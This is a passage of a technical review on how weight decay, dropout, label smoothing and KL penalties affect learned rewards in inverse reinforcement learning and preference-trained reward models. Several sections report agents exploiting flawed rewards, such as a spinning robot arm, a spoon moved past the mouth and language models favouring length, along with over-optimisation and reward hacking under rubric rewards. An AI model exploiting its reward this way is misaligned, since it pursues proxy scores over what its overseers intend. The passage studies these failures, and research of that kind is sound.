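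These results don't show how much the noise contributed, because the hybrid method also copies the expert's actions. It can also train the reward on true reward values where they are available, although it didn't in poker. Silue and colleagues varied the noise on its own only in MountainCar. There, strong noise that declined to a small but non-zero level worked best, which fits their explanation.

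Silue and colleagues also observed that the amount of direct copying that produces the best policy during training may not produce the best reward for a new agent. Tuning the method by imitation scores could therefore produce a worse reward. All the new agents trained in the original environments, and Silue and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards are not theoretically guaranteed to transfer.

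### Penalties on outputs and averages of several discriminators

Ovinnikov and colleagues look for a reward that fits every group of experts equally well. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, instead let each demonstrator have a slightly different reward. Their method, IRLEED, models demonstrator i as following the shared reward r plus a personal deviation εᵢ, with a level of randomness specific to that demonstrator.

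This creates a new way to overfit, because the model could set the shared reward to zero and explain each person's behaviour entirely by a separate deviation. To discourage this, Beliaev and Pedarsani put an L2 penalty on the outputs of the networks that represent the deviations, not on their weights. They do not penalise the shared reward. Suppose one demonstrator's behaviour implies a reward gap of 3 between two actions, and another's implies a gap of 1. The sum of squared deviations is smallest when the shared gap is 2 and the deviations are +1 and −1. The penalty therefore selects the average, which is sensible if the demonstrators' mistakes cancel. If both overvalue the first action by the same amount, the error stays in the shared reward.

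IRLEED worked well with poor demonstrators. In a gridworld with five demonstrators, its policies scored 30.3% higher than those of maximum-entropy IRL on average across 121 combinations of bias and randomness. A map of the rewards showed that maximum-entropy IRL overvalued a corner that the demonstrators visited too often, an error that IRLEED largely removed. In a simulated moon landing with three biased and erratic demonstrators, IRLEED reached 1.28 times the best demonstrator's return, compared with 0.68 for IQ-Learn.

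Beliaev and Pedarsani kept the penalty's strength at 0.01 and never tested the method without it, so how much it contributed is unknown. They examined the learned reward only in the gridworld, and they mention no L2 penalty in their account of that experiment. In the larger tasks, they added the deviations to IQ-Learn's Q-function or to its policy network, so the penalty shrank differences in long-run value or in behaviour and never acted on a reward directly.

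Averaging several discriminators is another option. If five networks make independent errors of equal size, the error of their average is about 45% as large. But networks trained on the same demonstrations also share errors, especially in regions that no demonstration covers, and averaging does not reduce these. Sapora and colleagues used five discriminators on the ant, and the learned reward still correlated only weakly with the true one. The averaging in Luo, Cao and Yu's method probably works for a different reason, because it includes early discriminators that can still detect poor behaviour.

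People often describe dropout as a way to approximate an ensemble with less compute, since each random mask selects a different smaller network. If that is right, dropout should have the same limits as an ordinary ensemble. Its smaller networks all train on the same data at the same time, so dropout wouldn't preserve what the discriminator learned early in training.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies trained new policies on frozen rewards learned with different weight decay strengths or dropout rates. Another paper may well contain such a test, perhaps in an appendix. Of the studies compared below, only the one by Ovinnikov and colleagues tested an L2 penalty on the reward network itself. It used a single penalty strength and did not train a new policy in a changed environment.

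| Regulariser | Shift tested | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty (Ovinnikov and colleagues) | None | Reward overfitted in two gridworlds | One weak setting, judged by eye |
| Lipschitz penalty (Ovinnikov and colleagues) | Robot physics | Beat no regulariser in 41 of 60 comparisons | Strength chosen per robot; lowered AIRL's returns on the humanoid |
| Causal invariance (Ovinnikov and colleagues) | Robot physics | Beat no regulariser in 58 of 60 comparisons | Strength chosen per robot; needs separate groups of demonstrations |
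| Information bottleneck (*Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*) | New settings | New policies could use the rewards | Learned noise may act differently from dropout |
| Noise on actions (Silue and colleagues) | None, but new agents | Matched or beat AIRL's rewards | Noise varied on its own in one task only |
| Autoencoder (Maathuis) | None | Helped in one game out of three | Reward never frozen |
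| L2 penalty on deviations (Beliaev and Pedarsani) | None | Better policies from poor demonstrators | Penalty never varied or removed |
| Averaged discriminators (Luo and colleagues) | Gravity | Agreed with the true reward on 91% to 94% of policy updates | Each reward judged on the policy it was training |

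## Indirect evidence from preference-trained reward models and from ordinary reinforcement learning

Researchers have used weight decay and dropout for longer outside IRL, on reward models trained on people's comparisons and on policies and value estimates trained with a known reward. Both cases show what these regularisers do when an agent acts on the learned model.

A preference-trained reward model resembles a frozen IRL reward. People pick the better of two pieces of behaviour, a network learns a reward that predicts their choices, and a policy then maximises that reward. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, people prefer A to B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), the same logistic function as in the one-state example. So if people always judge a pair the same way, the learned reward gap can grow without limit here too.

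Preference comparisons also include bad behaviour, which people mark as worse, whereas an expert's demonstrations mostly show good behaviour. A preference-trained reward should therefore do better than an IRL reward away from the expert's paths. A regulariser that isn't enough for preference-trained rewards is unlikely to be enough for IRL, but one that works for them may still fail in IRL.

### Tuning the penalty on held-out comparisons

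In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on simulated robots and Atari games. People compared clips of one to two seconds, and an ensemble of reward networks, usually three, learned from their choices. For each network, the researchers held out about 37% of the comparisons for validation. They adjusted the strength of an L2 penalty to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss; a ratio above 1.5 calls for a stronger penalty. On Atari, they also used dropout at a rate of 0.5.

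This rule sets λ without using the true reward, but it has no direct counterpart in adversarial imitation, where the right loss for the discriminator changes as the policy improves. Christiano and colleagues also rescaled the learned reward to a fixed standard deviation, so the L2 penalty could help only by changing the relative sizes of rewards.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports experiments with various parts of the method removed, including the L2 penalty, but it mainly discusses a different change. When people gave comparisons only at the beginning of training, the agent's behaviour later moved away from anything they had judged, and maximising the learned reward could lead to bizarre results. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which made the rallies very long. The L2 penalty was presumably still in place during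 these runs, and if so, it did not make up for the lack of new labels.

### How one comparison can mislead a reward model

Work on language models has often relied on early stopping. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) cite a 2022 observation by Ouyang and colleagues that a reward model's test loss can rise after a single pass through the data. They explain this with an example of three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once. If option 3 wins that single comparison, which has a probability of 27%, its best-fitting reward is infinitely higher than option 1's, and a policy that maximises the learned reward wrongly picks option 3.

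An L2 penalty on the three rewards can fix this if it is strong enough. If option 1 beats option 2 in 731 of the 1,000 comparisons, as expected, and the loss is a sum over comparisons, the learned rewards are:

| Penalty strength λ | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | −0.73 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.37 | −0.63 | 0.26 |

With λ = 1, the infinite gap shrinks to 0.18, but the policy still picks option 3. When λ is above about 1.5, it picks option 1. The penalty can change the best policy here because it shrinks a gap based on one comparison much more than a gap based on a thousand.

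Stopping early has a similar effect. Zhu and colleagues prove that one gradient step from equal rewards makes each option's reward proportional to its wins minus its losses, up to a constant. In the example, that difference is 461 for option 1, −462 for option 2 and only 1 for option 3.

The paper's own method changes the labels during training. After each pass, it replaces every label with a weighted average of the old label and the model's prediction. With a weight of 0.7 on the prediction, a label of 1 becomes 0.65 and then 0.545 if the model keeps rating the pair as equal. Labels for rare pairs therefore drift towards one half before the model can fit them, while the model fits common pairs before their labels change much. Training must still be stopped in time, because in the simplified equations the paper analyses, the reward gap can settle only at zero.

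They tested smoothed labels on reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, using a larger reward model to supply both the labels and the "true" reward. Under ordinary training, the test loss began to rise after one or two passes through the data, whereas with smoothed labels it kept falling until it levelled off. They then trained policies on the version of each reward model with the lowest validation loss. With ordinary training, the true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps, even though early stopping had already limited the overfitting, while with smoothed labels it kept rising. They did not compare the method with weight decay or dropout, so it is unclear whether either, if well tuned, would have done as well.

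### Accurate rewards that train bad policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* is a more direct test of weight decay. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward networks on 52,326 comparisons per task, labelled according to the true reward. They used validation data to choose the weight decay coefficient and to stop training early. They then trained a new policy on each finished reward for a million steps:

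| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the policy trained on the true reward, so the learned rewards had the wrong optima.

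In the feeding task, the learned reward depended on the signed distance between the spoon and the mouth. Nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where a smaller signed distance is better. Behind the patient's head the signed distance is negative, so the learned reward kept rising as the robot moved the spoon past the mouth. Held-out trajectories also approached from the front, so they couldn't reveal this error.

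Joint speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the network gave it a small positive weight, and the reaching arm learned to spin. If this weight is 0.01 and training speeds vary by 10, speed changes the reward by only 0.1 and rarely affects which trajectory wins a comparison. But a policy that spins at a speed of 1,000 gets a reward of 10 per step from speed alone. Weight decay might make the weight smaller, and a Lipschitz regulariser would limit it, but any positive weight can produce a large reward if the policy can increase the speed far enough.

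The weight decay coefficient with the best validation results was only 0.0001 for both reaching and feeding. The validation trajectories came from the same source as the training trajectories, so a stronger penalty was unlikely to improve validation accuracy. It might still have improved the policies, but Tien and colleagues didn't test this. Their results therefore show that weight decay tuned on validation data is not enough, but they don't show that weight decay has no effect.

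They did vary the size of the network. In one comparison, the larger network's reward was closer to the true reward than the smaller one's on the data used for reward learning (an EPIC distance of 0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the states that policies visited while training on the rewards (0.707 against 0.598). This supports limiting a reward's capacity, although both rewards were poor on those states.

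More data helped in feeding, where the success rate rose from 6% to 44% to 60% as the number of comparisons increased from 780 to 7,140 to 52,326. In reaching, the success rate rose only from 4% to 5% to 10%, and in scratching it stayed near zero. Estimation error therefore explains part of the failure in feeding but little of it in the other tasks. Removing inputs that didn't affect the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the policies in reaching, but this requires knowing which inputs matter, and no penalty can supply that information.

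Validation accuracy can also be a poor guide because it counts only which option in a pair gets the higher reward, not how much higher it is. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that corrupting 10% of the labels lowered one reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, while corrupting about 16% halved the average reward gap between the better and the worse response. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which compares ways of training a language model directly on preferences, the two methods with the highest held-out accuracy produced the responses with the lowest win rates. Tien and colleagues found that a reward with 99.5% validation accuracy could train a worse policy than one with 98.5%.

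Accuracy on a more varied validation set is a better measure of generalisation. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes summarisation data in which the training comparisons cover 47 pairs of policies and the validation comparisons cover 241. Even so, accuracy on such data does not measure how well the reward model judges behaviour that none of those policies produced.

### Over-optimisation and penalties on the policy

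When a policy trains on a learned reward for long enough, its true reward often rises and then falls, which researchers call *over-optimisation*. The usual remedy penalises the policy instead of the reward model. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most implementations as of 2026 penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) explains that this keeps the policy in the region where the reward model had good training data.

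With three options, one can calculate the effect exactly. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each option's starting probability by exp(κ × learned reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1. κ grows as the penalty weakens. Suppose the starting policy picks the three options with probabilities 10%, 89.9% and 0.1%, and the learned rewards are 1, 0 and a badly wrong 3. Only option 1 has any true reward, so the policy's true reward is the probability that it picks option 1:

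| κ | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 2.39 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 2.99 | 0.005 |

Halving all the learned rewards has the same effect as halving κ, so weight decay can appear to prevent over-optimisation when it has only strengthened the KL penalty relative to the rewards. A fair test would compare policies at the same KL divergence, as Zhu and colleagues did in their three-option-style simulations.

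A penalty on the policy can also fail. When Tien and colleagues penalised agents for leaving the training distribution, performance got worse. They estimated this divergence with a learned discriminator, which gave the agents another network to exploit.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) applies the idea of dropout to the reward. A language model is rewarded for meeting a list of written criteria, and the method randomly drops some of them at each training step. Late in training, this raised scores outside the training domain by up to 7 points and reduced signs of reward hacking. It hardly changed each run's best score, so stopping training at the right moment might have worked about as well. Unlike ordinary dropout, which acts only while the reward network is training, this method acts while the policy is training.

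### What recent reward models use instead

Estimation error is still substantial in language reward models. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) compares models trained on a full dataset with models trained on 10% of it, under identical settings. On the four datasets that allow this comparison, using the full data improved accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points. A regulariser could therefore help, at least on new comparisons of the same kind.

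These papers often use fixed settings for weight decay and dropout. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* trains its language model with a weight decay coefficient of 0.1 and a dropout rate of 0.05. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* switches dropout off. PPO compares an action's probability before and after an update, and dropout makes that probability vary at random. If two dropout masks give probabilities of 0.20 and 0.25, PPO measures a 25% change in a network that hasn't changed. This variation is a problem for the policy, and the paper turns dropout off in the reward model only for consistency.

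Some recent studies find that *label smoothing* helps. It trains the model towards a target such as 0.9 instead of 1. When one option in a pair always wins, the best-fitting reward gap is then log 9, or about 2.20, instead of infinity. Unlike the effect of a fixed L2 penalty, this limit doesn't weaken as data accumulate.

*GRAM* (2025) describes label smoothing as critical for training its reward models, although earlier work found it of little use for language models. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), which evaluates reward models for music, trained a model on automatically generated labels and tested it on real preferences. Without smoothing, the loss on real preferences rose substantially while accuracy changed much less, a sign of overconfidence. With smoothing, accuracy stayed at about 75% from 2,000 to 20,000 training steps, so the choice of stopping point mattered less. Both papers measured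 these improvements on held-out comparisons.

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) regularises the network's internal representation instead of shrinking its weights. *Fake it till You Make it* (2025) is closer to IRL than the other studies here because it learns a reward from examples of the desired output. It found that combining several models or augmenting the data generally beat a single plain reward model. The comparison used the reward to select among outputs, which optimises against the reward less strongly than training a policy to maximise it.

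*Aligning to Illusions* reports that a reward model trained on labels that were pure noise still ranked responses by length. *AutoRule* (2025) cites earlier work in which optimising length alone gave results comparable to optimising a learned reward. If length is the simplest pattern that fits the comparisons, a preference for simple models may strengthen this length bias.

### Inverse reinforcement learning for language models

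Language models also learn from demonstrations, which are written answers to prompts. The standard method, supervised fine-tuning, is behavioural cloning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) surveys IRL for language models.

When a language model generates text, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), so the dynamics are known and never change. A shaped reward that would mislead a robot under new dynamics is therefore harmless here. The reward must still generalise to new prompts, which are like new start states.

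*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), another survey, describes a method that applies the structure of adversarial imitation to written answers. It argues that IRL generalises better than cloning because cloning errors can grow with the square of the task's length. That argument concerns the policy trained alongside the reward and doesn't show that a new model could learn from the finished reward.

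*Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, supervised fine-tuning optimises a version of the IQ-Learn objective, so a fine-tuned model implies a reward for every token. The paper subtracts a baseline from this reward and uses the result to train the same model further. This is not a retraining test, because the policy starts from the model that supplied the reward. As in IQ-Learn, there is no separate reward network to regularise, so weight decay or dropout would change the policy and the reward together.

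All this work has the same limit as evidence about frozen rewards. A useful test would be to train rewards with several strengths of weight decay on answers to some prompts, freeze them, and use each to train a fresh model on prompts of a different kind.

### L2 penalties and dropout in ordinary reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the true reward, so a regulariser can only affect what the agent learns about acting. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) used DQN, an algorithm that trains a network to estimate the long-run value of each action. They trained agents on the default modes of four Atari games and tested them in nine altered modes. They combined an L2 penalty of strength 0.0001 with dropout rates of 5% in the convolutional layers and 10% in the first fully connected layer.

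The table gives scores for six of the nine altered modes, averaged over five runs. The first two score columns are for agents with no training in the new mode, and the other two are for agents that continued training in it for 50 million frames.

| Game and new mode | Plain, no new training | Regularised, no new training | Plain, after new training | Regularised, after new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
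| Freeway, more and faster traffic | 0.2 | 5.8 | 22.5 | 25.4 |
| Freeway, cars that change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 31.4 | 32.2 |
| Hero, start at level 5 | 82 | 117 | 497 | 4,105 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43 | 31 | 69 | 96 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 259 | 456 | 926 | 1,034 |
| Space Invaders, hidden aliens | 179 | 290 | 574 | 583 |

Without new training, the improvement was clear only in Freeway. In the other games it was small compared with the variation between runs, and in Breakout the regularised agents did worse. Even the Freeway result may be too optimistic, because the researchers chose the regularisation settings using that game, partly by how well agents did in its altered modes. Regularisation also lowered scores in the original modes, from 31.4 to 25.9 in Freeway and from 72.5 to 34.1 in Breakout.

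The benefit was more consistent after further training. In Hero, agents that began with a regularised network scored about eight times as high as those that began with an unregularised one. Farebrother and colleagues conclude that regularisation mainly helps the network learn features it can adapt to a similar task. A learned reward might benefit in the same way if the designer can collect a few demonstrations in the new environment and continue training the reward on them.

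They also tested the two regularisers separately in Freeway. The L2 penalty helped with the faster traffic but not with the cars that change speed, while moderate dropout helped with both. High dropout rates could stop the agent from learning at all, and the highest they tried were only 25% in the convolutional layers and 50% in the fully connected layer. Adversarial imitation worked best with even higher rates, so the best dropout rate for a value network is a poor guide to the best rate for a discriminator.

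Cobbe and colleagues reported in 2019 that L2 penalties and dropout also helped agents on new levels of a game. These results make it plausible that regularised networks learn more general features from the same data. However, the DQN value network in a new game mode only has to rank 18 actions in the states that the agent reaches. By contrast, a policy trained on a frozen learned reward can spend millions of steps searching for states where that reward is too high.
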